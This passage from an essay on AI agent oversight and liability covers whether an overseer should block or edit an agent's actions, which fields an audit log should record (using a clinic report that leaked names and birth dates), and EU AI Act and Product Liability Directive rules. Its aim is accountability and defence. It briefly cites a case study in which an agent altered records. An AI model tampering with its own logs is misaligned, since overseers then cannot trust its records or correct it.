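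Refusing to edit is also a choice, but the overseer doesn't have to edit. It can block the action and return it to the agent, which prevents the leak without making the overseer the author of the report. If the block itself does damage, as it might halfway through a database move, the overseer shares responsibility for that too. Whichever design it uses, an overseer that releases an action has a duty to check all of it, including the parts it didn't write.

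### What the log has to show

Nobody can settle these questions afterwards if the system saves only the action that ran. The published report would show three names on a chart, but not whether the agent or the editor put them there.

| What to record | In the clinic example | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| The proposed action | The full report, as the agent submitted it | What the agent chose |
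| The flag | A warning about the appendix, with the time and the monitor's version | What the overseer knew |
| The critique | The exact message to the agent, or a note that there was none | What the agent could have corrected |
| Each change and its author | An employee deleted the appendix, and nobody changed the chart | Who added the harmful part or left it in |
| What ran | The published file and its address | What caused the harm |

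The log should also show what each party could see, because an employee who had the chart on screen is in a different position from one who saw only a list of file names. The agent's transcript isn't a reliable substitute, because a customer's program can change a Claude Code action without notifying the agent. The agent also shouldn't be able to write to the log, since one of Anthropic's case studies involved an agent that altered records.

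Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Providers and the organisations using the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months. For most systems, the Act doesn't list the fields a log must contain, so a company might comply without saving the original version of an edited action.

Under the Product Liability Directive, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. But the order covers evidence that the company has, so the presumption may not help a victim if nobody recorded the edit. Six months may also be too short a time to keep the log, because victims have three years to bring a claim once they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. But in the clinic example, keeping the log for longer would also mean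 keeping the agent's original report, with all twelve names and birth dates.
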